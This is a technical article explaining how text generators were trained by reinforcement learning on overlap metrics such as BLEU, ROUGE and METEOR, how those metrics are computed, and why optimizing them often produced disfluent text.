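# Unreadable text from reinforcement learning on ROUGE, BLEU and other automatic metrics

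## How text generators came to be trained on their own test scores

Text generators are programs that summarize articles, caption pictures, translate, or hold conversations. Researchers usually judge them with an automatic metric, a second program that scores a text, in most cases by comparing it with a reference, which is a text that a person wrote for the same input. The best-known metrics, BLEU for translation and ROUGE for summaries, count the words and runs of words that the two texts share. Between about 2015 and 2022, many research groups also used the metrics to train the generators. The generator wrote a text, the metric scored it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the generator to make high-scoring texts more probable. In several well-documented cases, the score went up and the text became harder to read.

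### Writing one word at a time

Most of these generators were encoder-decoder networks. *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014) proposed the design, and a few months later Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, used a larger version to translate whole sentences from English into French. The encoder goes through the input word by word and turns it into a list of numbers, 8,000 of them in the system of Sutskever and colleagues. The decoder starts from those numbers and computes, for every word in its vocabulary, the probability that this word comes first in the output. The program picks a word and feeds it back into the decoder, which computes a fresh set of probabilities for the second word. The loop runs until the program picks a special end-of-sentence mark. The probability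 of a whole output $y$ for an input $x$ is therefore a product of single-word probabilities:

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x)$$

Later systems replaced the single fixed list of numbers with attention, a mechanism that lets the decoder draw on particular stretches of the input at each step. Captioning systems used an image-recognition network as the encoder. Today's large language models still use the same loop.

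Training such a network takes many pairs of inputs and references. Maximum-likelihood training adjusts the network until it gives high probability to each next word of the reference $y^*$, by minimizing this loss:

$$L_{ML}=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y^*_t \mid y^*_1,\dots,y^*_{t-1},x)$$

A reference word adds 0.69 to the loss if the network gives it probability 0.5, and 4.6 if the network gives it 0.01. The words after the bar always come from the reference, so even if the network would have chosen a wrong third word, it receives the correct one before predicting the fourth. This practice is called teacher forcing.

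This loss counts every word, including articles and prepositions, as well as the full stop. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, therefore call it "essentially a conditional language model". A network has to learn grammar to do well on it, so fluency needed no separate training objective. Word-overlap scores do not consistently reward grammar in this way.

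### Greedy decoding, sampling and beam search

The trained network only supplies probabilities, and a decoding method turns them into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable word at every step. Sampling draws each word at random in proportion to its probability, so the same input can give different texts on different runs.

Greedy decoding can miss the most probable text. Suppose one first word has probability 0.6 and its best continuation 0.3, while another has probability 0.4 and a continuation with 0.9. Greedy decoding picks the more probable first word and produces a text with probability 0.18, although one with 0.36 was available. Checking every possible text would avoid this mistake, but with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a ten-word headline has $10^{40}$ candidates, and the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) presents exhaustive search only as an illustration. Beam search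 is the usual compromise. It keeps a small number of partial texts, extends each by every possible word, and discards all but the most probable few. Sutskever and colleagues got a BLEU score of 33.00 from five combined networks with a beam of one, 34.50 with a beam of two and 34.81 with a beam of twelve. Decoding time grows in proportion to the width of the beam.

The decoding method can ruin a text even when the model was trained without reinforcement learning. In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) had GPT-2, a 2019 language model trained by maximum likelihood, continue Wikipedia passages for up to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). On a measure of repeated four-token runs, where 0 means no repetition, greedy decoding scored 0.90, beam search 0.81 and plain sampling 0.19. Summaries and captions are shorter and more constrained by their input, but maximum-likelihood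 summarizers of the period also produced repetitive text. A repeated phrase in the output of a metric-trained system is therefore weak evidence against the metric, unless the same network with the same decoding produced text without such repetition before it was trained on the metric.

### Two complaints about maximum likelihood

Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) argued for a different training method in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, citing two problems with the existing one.

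Ranzato and colleagues named the first problem exposure bias. The network is trained only to continue correct text, but in use it continues its own. After one bad word, it has to continue from text unlike anything in its training, which makes another bad word more likely. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, also from 2015, introduced an early remedy that stayed within maximum likelihood. It replaced some of the reference words in the input with the network's own predictions, and replaced more of them as training went on. Ranzato and colleagues found a flaw in this method. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the network has so far produced "I took a walk", the target for the next position is still "walk", so the network learns to write the word twice.

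The harm from exposure bias is less clear than its popularity as an argument suggests. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) gave a language model beginnings of 20 to 60 words, some written by people and some by the model itself, and compared the continuations. If errors accumulate, the human beginnings should lead to better text, and the advantage should grow as the beginnings get longer. The ratio of the two BLEU scores stayed between 0.998 and 1.003, with no trend. Shuffling the words in the human beginnings lowered the score by only 6 to 10%.

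Arora and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion. In theory, the total error of such a model over $T$ words lies between $T\epsilon$, if mistakes do not compound, and $T^2\epsilon$ in the worst case, where $\epsilon$ is the average error per word on correct text. Using a fine-tuned GPT-2 as a stand-in for the true distribution of text, they measured growth close to the worst case. The total error exceeded $T\epsilon$ by 61% with greedy decoding, 70% with beam search and 39% with sampling. The two studies probably disagree partly because He and colleagues used sampling, where the effect is smaller, and compared the quality of the continuations instead of their probabilities. These measurements came years after the remedies. Arora and colleagues note that the inventors of those remedies reported better scores without showing that less exposure bias was the reason.

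Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking When It Strays*, still find exposure bias in small reasoning models that learn from the worked solutions of larger ones. A common answer now is on-policy distillation, in which the small model writes its own text and the larger model supplies a target at every token. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) traces this method back to scheduled sampling and to Ranzato and colleagues. Wang and colleagues show that the larger model gives poorer guidance when it has to continue a flawed text. But the method lets a model train on its own text without any overlap metric, so exposure bias by itself never required BLEU or ROUGE as a reward.

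The second complaint did give a reason to train directly on the metric. Researchers trained models to maximize likelihood but reported BLEU or ROUGE scores, and a higher likelihood doesn't always bring a higher score. Paulus and colleagues explain that an article has many acceptable summaries, with different wording and sentence order. ROUGE allows for some of this variation, but the likelihood loss rewards only the one reference summary, in its exact order.

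Ranzato and colleagues trained a network with ROUGE as the reward, and on a headline-writing task its score on ROUGE-2, the variant that counts word pairs, rose from 13.01 to 16.22. Its BLEU score, however, was 5.80, well below the 8.16 achieved with plain maximum likelihood. They took this as a reason to train on whichever metric the test will use, but it is at least as good a reason to suspect that the gain was specific to the metric in the reward. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016) gave another reason for doubt in *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*. They pointed out that captions written by people scored lower on the standard metrics than those from the systems that won a 2015 captioning contest, although people were still much better at the task.

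### Why the score cannot simply replace the loss

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. An algorithm calculates how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. This requires a loss that responds to small changes, and an overlap metric doesn't respond to them. If the decoder gives "sat" a probability of 0.41 and "lay" 0.39, greedy decoding writes "sat". Raising 0.41 to 0.412 changes neither the text nor the BLEU score, so the slope is zero. The word changes only when "lay" overtakes "sat", and the score then jumps, so the slope is undefined at that point.

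Reinforcement learning gets around this by using the average score of texts sampled from the network. The average does change smoothly as the network's probabilities change, and an algorithm can estimate its slope from the samples and their scores without knowing how the metric computes them. Any function can therefore serve as the reward, which makes the method attractive but also dangerous, because the function may ignore grammar.

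### Disfluent, false and dull text

Generated text can be bad in different ways, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

In disfluent text, sentences break off, words repeat, or function words follow one another without forming a phrase. For *SummEval* (2020), Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues had experts rate news summaries separately for fluency and for consistency with the article, on a scale up to 5. One summary, about a palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover, contained the phrase "caught on camera camera camera". It averaged 1.7 for fluency but 5.0 for consistency.

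Summarization systems can also produce the opposite, text that is fluent but false. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, asked trained annotators to check one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles and found unsupported material in more than 70% of the summaries. Given a story about Zac Goldsmith's candidacy for mayor of London, one system produced a grammatical sentence that wrongly called his rival Sadiq Khan a former mayor. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes summaries by large language models as fluent and coherent but still prone to include invented material.

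Fluent but dull text is correct and has almost no content, like the replies of a chatbot that answers most questions with "I don't know". Repetition can make text disfluent, as when a caption repeats a phrase within a sentence, or dull, as when a chatbot gives everybody the same well-formed answer.

Networks that have never received a metric reward also write false and dull text, so this history focuses on disfluent text, particularly the disfluency that begins when a metric becomes the reward.

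### The main works, 2015 to 2026

- **2015:** Ranzato and colleagues trained headline writers, translators and captioners on ROUGE and BLEU, and the scores rose by one to three points.
- **2016:** Liu and colleagues rewarded captions with SPICE, a metric of meaning that ignores syntax, and got long, repetitive sentences.
- **2017:** Paulus and colleagues trained a summarizer on ROUGE alone and got the highest ROUGE-1 and the lowest readability of their three models.
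- **2018–2019:** Several groups added likelihood terms or hand-made rewards to hold off non-fluent output, and others began to reward similarity of meaning, according to the history in Gehrmann (2025), *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*.
- **2020–2022:** Researchers at OpenAI used a reward model that had learned from human preferences, first for summaries and then for the assistant InstructGPT.
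- **May 2025:** Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, went back to BLEU as the reward, this time for large pretrained models, and human evaluators rated the output on a par with that of models trained on a reward model.
- **March 2026:** *Mending the Holes* (2026) documented errors that learned translation metrics overlook and that reinforcement learning then exploits.
- **April 2026:** *Beyond Overlap Metrics* (2026) rewarded a dialogue summarizer with a mixture of ROUGE, a learned similarity score and a length term.
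- **July 2026:** *MMLDSum-LLM* (2026) used ROUGE as a reward for summaries of long documents, and *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) used chrF, which counts shared runs of characters, for legal translation.
- **July 2026:** *Translation with Thought* (2026) added BLEU to the reward after training on a learned metric alone had led to vague paraphrases and copied source words.
- **November 2026:** *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reported stray non-English tokens in the middle of stories by a model whose reward came from its own judgments.

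## What overlap metrics count and what they miss

Judging generated text by hand is slow. Lin (2004) estimated in *ROUGE* that even a simple manual evaluation on the scale of the Document Understanding Conference, a yearly contest for summarization programs, would take more than 3,000 hours. A program that counts shared words takes seconds, and developers can rerun it after every change. BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR were designed to compare finished systems, or successive versions of one system, over a whole test set.

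### BLEU

Researchers at IBM designed BLEU for machine translation. It measures precision, the share of n-grams in the candidate (the text under evaluation) that also occur in a reference. For n-grams $g$ of length $n$:

$$p_n=\frac{\sum_{g}\min\big(\text{count}_{cand}(g),\,\text{count}_{ref}(g)\big)}{\sum_{g}\text{count}_{cand}(g)}$$

Taking the minimum is called clipping. Without it, a candidate consisting of the word "the" eight times would have perfect word precision against any reference containing "the", whereas clipping gives credit for only two of the eight if the reference contains the word twice. If there are several references, the limit is the n-gram's highest count in any one of them.

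Precision alone would favor very short outputs, because two safe words can easily both be right. BLEU therefore includes a brevity penalty, which depends on the candidate's length $c$ and the reference's length $r$:

$$BP=\begin{cases}1 & c>r\\ e^{\,1-r/c} & c\le r\end{cases}\qquad \text{BLEU}=BP\cdot\exp\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{N}w_n\log p_n\Big)$$

Usually $N$ is 4 and each weight $w_n$ is 1/4. BLEU's inventors took single-word matches as evidence that the content was right, and longer matches as evidence of fluency.

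BLEU takes a geometric mean of precisions, so a single precision of zero makes the whole score zero. Many sentences share no four-word run with their reference and therefore score zero. Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, warn that BLEU scores for single sentences can be meaningless for this reason. BLEU's inventors intended it for whole test sets, where the problem hardly arises. But reinforcement learning needs a score for each output, so researchers who trained on BLEU had to smooth the counts or use a sentence-level variant such as GLEU.

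### ROUGE

Lin built ROUGE for summaries. Its simplest form, ROUGE-N, divides the number of matching n-grams by the number in the reference, so it measures recall, the share of the reference that the candidate recovers:

$$\text{ROUGE-N}=\frac{\text{matching } n\text{-grams}}{n\text{-grams in the reference}}$$

ROUGE-1 counts matching words and ROUGE-2 counts matching word pairs. Recall never falls when a candidate gets longer. This property did little harm in the contests Lin worked with, where summaries had a target length such as 10 or 100 words. Researchers now often report an F-score, which combines recall with precision and so penalizes superfluous words.

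ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with gaps of any size between them. For a reference of $m$ words and a candidate of $n$ words:

$$R=\frac{LCS}{m},\qquad P=\frac{LCS}{n},\qquad F=\frac{(1+\beta^2)RP}{R+\beta^2P}$$

The parameter $\beta$ sets the weight of recall, and at $\beta=1$ recall and precision count equally. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". The candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" have the same ROUGE-2 score because each shares only the pair "the gunman" with the reference. Their ROUGE-L scores differ, at 3/4 for the first and 2/4 for the second.

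ROUGE-L takes word order into account but ignores gaps between matching words. Lin points out that four matching words in a row score the same as four with unrelated words between them. He proposed a variant, ROUGE-W, that gives extra credit for consecutive matches. In his example, it scores the consecutive words 0.571 and the separated ones 0.286, but ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L remained the usual choices.

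When a summary has several sentences, ROUGE-L compares each reference sentence with every summary sentence and pools the matches. If one summary sentence contains the first two words of a five-word reference sentence, and another contains its first, third and fifth, the pooled recall is 4/5, even if neither sentence contains all four matched words.

### METEOR

Banerjee and Lavie considered BLEU's longer n-grams too indirect a measure of grammatical form. METEOR, which they also designed for translation, pairs each word of the candidate with at most one word of the reference. It matches identical words first, then words with the same stem, then synonyms. If several pairings match equally many words, it picks the one that rearranges them least. Precision $P$ and recall $R$ over these matches go into an average that strongly favors recall:

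$$F_{mean}=\frac{10PR}{R+9P}$$

METEOR then groups the matched words into chunks, which are runs that are adjacent and in the same order in both texts. The more chunks there are for a given number of matches, the larger the penalty:

$$\text{Penalty}=0.5\left(\frac{\text{chunks}}{\text{matches}}\right)^3,\qquad \text{METEOR}=F_{mean}\,(1-\text{Penalty})$$

The penalty removes half the score if no two matched words are neighbors in both texts, and never more than half.

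### A fluent sentence and a broken one

Suppose the reference caption for a photograph is "the man rode a horse along the beach". One candidate, "a rider galloped a horse by the sea", is good English and means nearly the same thing. Another, "the man a horse the . the beach", is not a sentence. The table also includes scores for the second candidate reshuffled, "the beach . the a horse the man".

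| | Fluent | Broken | Reshuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching words | 3/8 | 6/8 | 6/8 |
| Matching word pairs | 1/7 | 3/7 | 3/7 |
| BLEU, words and pairs only | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| ROUGE-L | 3/8 | 6/8 | 4/8 |
| METEOR, identical words only | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.53 |

All four texts have eight tokens, counting the full stop, so precision equals recall and the brevity penalty has no effect. Standard BLEU, which uses n-grams up to four, scores all three candidates zero because none of them shares a three-word run with the reference.

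The fluent sentence matches the reference only in "a", "horse" and "the". Clipping removes the second "a". The sentence gets no more credit for "rider" than it would for "truck", because the metrics compare words, not what they refer to. METEOR's synonym step would not match "rider" with "man" or "sea" with "beach", since these pairs are not synonyms.

The broken candidate matches the reference on "the", "man", "a", "horse", "the" and "beach". It has no verb, but lacking one loses it only one match, the same as lacking "along". ROUGE-L allows gaps, so it counts "the man" and "a horse" as part of one matching sequence even though the verb between them is missing. The three matching pairs are "the man", "a horse" and "the beach", each an article with its noun, and a generator can produce such pairs without forming a sentence. The other pairs in the broken text, such as "horse the" and "the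 .", match nothing, and neither do "rider galloped" and "by the" in the fluent one. An overlap metric scores a good English word pair that is absent from the reference the same as a pair no English speaker would write.

METEOR's penalty wrongly favors the broken candidate here. The broken candidate has six matches in three chunks, for a penalty of 0.06, while the fluent one has three matches in two chunks, for a penalty of 0.15. The penalty depends only on the matched words, and the fluent sentence has few of them.

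A second reference that mentioned a rider and the sea would narrow the gap, and captioning datasets typically offer five references per picture. But most news summarization datasets have only one, and people differ widely over what a summary should contain. For *Neural Text Summarization* (Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues, 2019), annotators summarized 100 news articles, averaging about 17 sentences each, and marked the sentences they had drawn on. At least three annotators agreed on 0.63 sentences per article, and all five agreed on 0.028, or about three sentences in the whole collection. *Evaluation Should Not Ignore Variation* (Casola, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluations of summaries still often overlook this variety in human writing.

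### How many orders get the same BLEU score

The reshuffled candidate has the same BLEU score as the original broken one. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) shows how general this is. Its example is a machine translation of a news sentence about a man led to a plane bound for Miami. The translation has 18 words and punctuation marks, which form 17 neighboring pairs. Ten of those pairs occur in one of the four references. Cutting between the two words of each of the other seven pairs gives eight pieces, and any rearrangement of the pieces keeps all the matching pairs. It also keeps the longer matches, because a matching run of three or four words consists of matching pairs and so lies within one piece.

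In general, a sentence of $k$ words with $b$ matching pairs has $k-1-b$ places to cut and therefore $k-b$ pieces, which allow

$$(k-b)!$$

orders with at least the same score. For the Miami sentence, this is $8!=40{,}320$. One of these versions begins "which will he was , when taken Appeared calm". For the broken horse caption, it is $5!=120$. Callison-Burch and colleagues also counted the possible orders for the output of the system with the second-highest BLEU score in a 2005 evaluation run by NIST, the US standards agency, and some sentences had more than $10^{73}$. Reordering is not the only freedom. The words "when" and "taken" match nothing in the references of the Miami sentence, so "black" and "helicopters" would do just as well.

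The number of orders falls as a translation gets closer to a reference, and an exact copy has only one. ROUGE-L and METEOR are less permissive, as the last column of the table shows, although both still rate the reshuffled words above the fluent sentence. If a grammatical order and a scrambled one have equal scores, training on the metric favors neither, so any grammar the reward does not protect has to come from elsewhere, such as earlier maximum-likelihood training. The horse example is more worrying because the broken text scores higher than the fluent text, so training on the metric would favor it.

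### Hand-made attacks

Researchers demonstrated such weaknesses by hand years before anyone trained neural networks on these metrics. Sjöbergh (2007), in *Older Versions of the ROUGEeval Summarization Evaluation System Were Easier to Fool*, built summaries using a simple greedy rule to pick each next word from a Markov model of the source text, which is essentially a table of which words tend to follow which. The summaries got high ROUGE scores, although human readers would not have considered them good.

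Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia (2020), in *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics*, tried a different attack, using fluent but nearly empty text. They searched training data for the one sentence that would get the highest BLEU score if it were given as the answer to every item in a test set. For MSVD, a collection of short videos with up to 41 reference captions each, this was "A man is playing". It scored 30.6, while the best captioning system they cite scored 47.9. Its METEOR score of 23.4 was close to the 24.3 of a strong earlier system. In a dialogue test set, replying "Where do you want to go?" to everything scored 3.8, against 4.5 for a neural dialogue model. The attack was much weaker on COCO, the standard set of captioned photographs, where the best constant sentence scored 9.1 and a good system 34.4. On every dataset, the attack worked poorly against CIDEr, a captioning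 metric that gives less weight to common n-grams.

In another experiment, Caglayan and colleagues used one human caption for each COCO picture as the candidate and the other four as references, then replaced selected words in the candidates with a meaningless placeholder. Replacing "people" lowered BLEU from 19.95 to 19.53, while replacing "a" lowered it to 9.20. Part of the difference is due to frequency, since "a" makes up about a sixth of the words, but replacing the same number of randomly chosen content words lowered BLEU only to 13.63. A caption without its articles is still easy to understand, while one missing that many nouns, verbs and adjectives may not be. METEOR fell slightly further when the content words were replaced, to 19.58, than when "a" was replaced, to 20.03. Under BLEU, a generator can gain more by putting articles in the expected places than by finding the right nouns.

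### Good texts with high scores, and high scores for bad texts

Liu and colleagues proposed two requirements for a captioning metric. Captions that people consider good should get high scores, and captions with high scores should be ones that people consider good. A metric that gave every caption full marks would meet the first requirement but fail the second. Liu and colleagues concluded from the repetitive captions their SPICE-trained model produced that SPICE also met only the first.

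BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR can fail both. The fluent horse sentence is good but scores low, and the broken one is bad but scores higher. The low scores of human captions beside the winners of the 2015 captioning contest were also cases of good text scoring low. Caglayan and colleagues later measured the gap on COCO by scoring captions against other human captions of the same picture. Human captions averaged 19.5 BLEU, and a captioning system's averaged 30.3. Callison-Burch and colleagues found that BLEU greatly underrated Systran, a translation program that used hand-written rules. Judges preferred its output to that of a statistical system with a slightly higher BLEU score.

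Low scores for good texts matter a great deal when researchers rank systems, because a good system may lose. For training, it matters more that bad texts get low scores. A generator can still learn to write other good texts if some get low scores, but when bad texts get high scores, training can lead to them, even if no system had produced such texts before.

### Why correlation with human judgment is not enough

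People usually justify automatic metrics by their correlation with human ratings. Banerjee and Lavie compared average scores with average ratings for seven Chinese-to-English translation systems. The correlation was 0.817 for BLEU and 0.964 for METEOR, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But single-word recall alone reached 0.941, and it ignores word order, so it would give a perfect score to the reference's words in alphabetical order. It predicted the human ratings closely even though it ignores grammar and half of each rating was for fluency. The other half was for adequacy (how much of the meaning came through).

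Systems that found more of the right words probably also tended to put them into better sentences. Nothing in the metric guarantees that this holds beyond those seven systems. A system trained to raise its word recall could do so without improving its sentences, and the correlation would then disappear.

The metric's score for a text $y$ is $m(y)=q(y)+e(y)$, where $q$ is the quality people would see in it and $e$ is the metric's error. If the errors are small or unsystematic among the texts of ordinary systems, $m$ correlates well with $q$. Training then raises the average of $m$ through whatever changes raise it most easily, some of which increase $q$ and others only $e$. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target.

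Reinforcement learning scores individual outputs, but training averages over many thousands of them, so a metric's random errors largely cancel out, as they do in the average over a test set. This makes METEOR's low correlation with human ratings of individual sentences, which Banerjee and Lavie found was only 0.331 in the same Chinese data, less dangerous. Credit for articles in the expected places does not cancel out, because it favors the same kind of text in every update. It may have contributed to a clear failure reported in *No Metrics Are Perfect*, in which Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018) rewarded a program for the METEOR scores of its picture stories and got strings of function words.

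Even when no system has been trained on a metric, the metric's correlation with human judgments can depend on which systems are compared. Callison-Burch and colleagues examined seven entries in the 2005 evaluation, which translated Arabic into English. Six were fully automatic and similar in design. For the seventh, English speakers chose among machine translations of individual phrases and edited the result. The judges ranked it first, but BLEU ranked it sixth. BLEU accounted for 74% of the variation in fluency ratings among the six similar systems, but only 0.2% when the seventh was included. In this case BLEU gave good text a low score, but because the correlation depended on the systems being similar, one should also be wary of using old correlations to justify trusting a generator's scores after training has changed how it writes.

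Lin originally tested ROUGE against ratings of content coverage, not fluency. Judges estimated how much of a human summary's content a system had reproduced. Leaving out function words often improved the agreement between ROUGE and these ratings. For 100-word summaries of several articles in the 2001 contest, it raised the correlation for ROUGE-1 from 0.48 to 0.86. Function words help turn a list of topics into sentences, so a metric that works better without them can hardly measure fluency. Kryściński and colleagues add that the early validation used data and systems very different from those of 2019, and that ROUGE correlated only weakly with human judgment on the news summaries common by then.

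Despite these limits, the metrics can be useful, even as optimization targets. By 2006, translation researchers routinely tuned their systems to maximize BLEU, and Callison-Burch and colleagues, though critical of the metric, considered this an appropriate use until a better one was available. Denkowski and Lavie (2011) released separate versions of METEOR for ranking systems and for tuning them, and tuning an Urdu-English system with the latter gave better results than tuning it with BLEU. Later, Chang and colleagues found that BLEU agrees well with people's preferences among chatbot answers. But tuning in the older translation systems adjusted only the relative weights of a limited set of components, typically including a language model that favored fluent English. Reinforcement learning on a neural generator can change the probability of every word in every context, so it has far more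 ways to raise the score at the expense of grammar.

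## How a metric score changes the model's word choices

Training on a metric repeats the same steps many thousands of times. The model samples an output, and the metric scores it. The training program then subtracts a baseline, an estimate of the expected score for that input. It changes the network's parameters to make every word in the sample more probable if the difference is positive, or less probable if it is negative. The program uses only the final score, so it has no information about which words raised or lowered it.

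### From a score to a gradient

The goal is to maximize the average score of the model's outputs. Write $\theta$ for the network's parameters and $r(y)$ for the score of a text $y$. For an input $x$, the average is

$$J(\theta)=\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(y)$$

The sum runs over every possible text, far too many to compute. But the derivative of a logarithm gives $\nabla p=p\,\nabla\log p$, and the score of a given text does not depend on the parameters, so

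$$\nabla J=\sum_y r(y)\,\nabla p_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(y)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[r(y)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The last expression is an average over the model's own outputs, which a program can estimate from a single sample. The probability of a text is a product over its words, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\nabla J\approx r(y)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla\log p_\theta(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x)$$

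This is the REINFORCE rule, which Williams developed in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (1992), long before anyone used it for captioning. He proved that its updates follow the gradient of the expected reward on average, although any single update may point the wrong way.

The decoder computes a number $z_w$, called a logit, for every word $w$ in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $p_w=e^{z_w}/\sum_v e^{z_v}$. If $p$ is the probability of the sampled word, the derivative of $\log p$ is $1-p$ with respect to that word's own logit and $-p_w$ with respect to the logit of every other word $w$. REINFORCE multiplies these derivatives by the score. Maximum-likelihood training uses the same formulas with the reference word in place of the sampled one, but doesn't multiply by a score. Ranzato and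 colleagues therefore describe the sampled word as a surrogate target. The model trains on its own text as if it were a reference, with a weight that depends on the metric.

### Subtracting a baseline

BLEU and ROUGE scores are never negative, so the rule as it stands never pushes a sampled word down directly. Bad outputs lose probability only because good ones gain more. Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the score changes this without changing the average update, as long as $b$ does not depend on the sample:

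$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=b\sum_y\nabla p_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla 1=0$$

The probabilities always sum to 1, so their gradients cancel.

An invented example shows how a baseline helps. A model chooses between two words, each with probability 0.5, and the metric gives 1.1 for the first and 1.0 for the second. Without a baseline, sampling the first word changes its logit by $1.1\times0.5=+0.55$, and sampling the second changes the first word's logit by $1.0\times(-0.5)=-0.50$. The average of $+0.025$ is correct, but each update is at least twenty times as large, and half of them go in the wrong direction. With a baseline of 1.05, the two updates are $0.05\times0.5$ and $-0.05\times(-0.5)$. Both equal $+0.025$, so this baseline removes all the noise, though real baselines remove only part of it.

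Williams notes that without a baseline, positive rewards make the model's choices drift like a biased random walk, which can end at the worse option. In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) adapted a German-English model to subtitles of TED talks, using BLEU as the reward. Plain REINFORCE raised the model's BLEU score from 20.35 to 22.62, while REINFORCE with the running average of past rewards as its baseline reached 24.53.

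### The model's own greedy output as the baseline

Ranzato and colleagues trained a separate predictor to supply the baseline. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, found a simpler one. For each picture, the program produces two captions, a sample $y^s$ and the greedy caption $\hat y$, and scores both:

$$\nabla J\approx\big(r(y^s)-r(\hat y)\big)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla\log p_\theta(y^s_t\mid y^s_1,\dots,y^s_{t-1},x)$$

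Training makes samples that score higher than the greedy caption more probable and lower-scoring samples less probable. The system would produce the greedy caption in use, so training directly targets improvements on it. Rennie and colleagues compared three versions of a captioning model trained on CIDEr, whose scores are usually multiplied by 100. Plain REINFORCE reached 110.4, a learned baseline 113.2 and the self-critical baseline 113.8. Paulus and colleagues used the same formula to train summarizers on ROUGE.

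At the start of self-critical training, most samples score well below the greedy caption, so most updates are negative. A negative update lowers the probability of the sampled words and raises the logit of each alternative in proportion to its current probability. The most likely alternatives gain the most, and the model becomes more certain of its choices. For a test picture of a bird, Rennie and colleagues' maximum-likelihood and self-critical models both ranked "a white bird flying over a body of water" first, but the average probability per word was about 0.63 in the maximum-likelihood model and 0.98 in the self-critical model.

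*A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (Luo, 2020) replaced the greedy score with the average score of the other samples for the same picture. With five samples per picture, this reduced the noise further and raised a strong captioning model's CIDEr score from 126.6 to 129.6. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method for training large language models, uses a similar baseline. It subtracts the average reward of a group of samples from each sample's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of those rewards.

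### A fragment that pays

Suppose the greedy caption for a picture is "a man riding a horse", which scores 1.10, and the program samples "a man riding a horse on a", which scores 1.20. These numbers are invented, though captioning systems of 2016 had average CIDEr scores of about this size. The fragment can score higher because its word pair "on a" matches phrases in the references such as "on a beach", and an overlap metric does not check that a noun follows.

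The difference is 0.10, and the program multiplies the gradient of every word's log-probability by it, including those for "riding", "on", the final "a" and the end mark that cuts the phrase off. The table shows the resulting change in each sampled word's logit, $0.10\times(1-p)$, for a step size of 1.

| Sampled word | Probability before | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.90 | +0.010 |
| man | 0.80 | +0.020 |
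| riding | 0.80 | +0.020 |
| a | 0.90 | +0.010 |
| horse | 0.90 | +0.010 |
| on | 0.10 | +0.090 |
| a | 0.60 | +0.040 |
| end mark | 0.02 | +0.098 |

The factor is the same at every position, but it changes some logits more than others. The model was already nearly certain of the first five words, so their logits hardly move. The largest changes are to "on" and the end mark, the two choices that turned a complete caption into a broken one. Without updates from other samples, fewer than thirty such updates would raise the probability of stopping after "on a" from 0.02 to 0.2. Real training takes smaller steps. Rennie and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00005 for this stage, a tenth of the initial rate for maximum-likelihood training.

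If the fragment keeps scoring above the baseline, greedy decoding will eventually produce it, and the baseline for this picture then becomes 1.20. New samples of the fragment no longer make it more probable, because they only equal the baseline. But the complete, grammatical caption "a man riding a horse" now scores 0.10 below the baseline, so training makes every word of that caption less probable whenever the model samples it.

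### Scoring each word separately

One may suspect that the trouble lies in giving every word the same credit. Williams already attributed the slowness of his method on multi-step tasks to "spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times". Liu and colleagues objected that a word does not generally deserve the score of the whole sentence, and they estimated a value for each word with Monte Carlo rollouts. After each sampled word $y_t$, the model completes the caption $K$ times by sampling, and the metric scores all the completions. The value of the word is their average:

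$$Q(y_1,\dots,y_t)\approx\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}r\big(y_1,\dots,y_t,\tilde y^{(k)}_{t+1},\dots,\tilde y^{(k)}_{T_k}\big)$$

Here $\tilde y^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th completion, and $T_k$ is the length of the finished caption. If the word is the end mark, its value is the score of the finished caption. The baseline is a small network's prediction of the average value at each position, so the update depends on whether a word did better than the alternatives at the same point. With the extra sampling, training took only about twice as long as maximum likelihood training, partly because the program can compute the completions in parallel.

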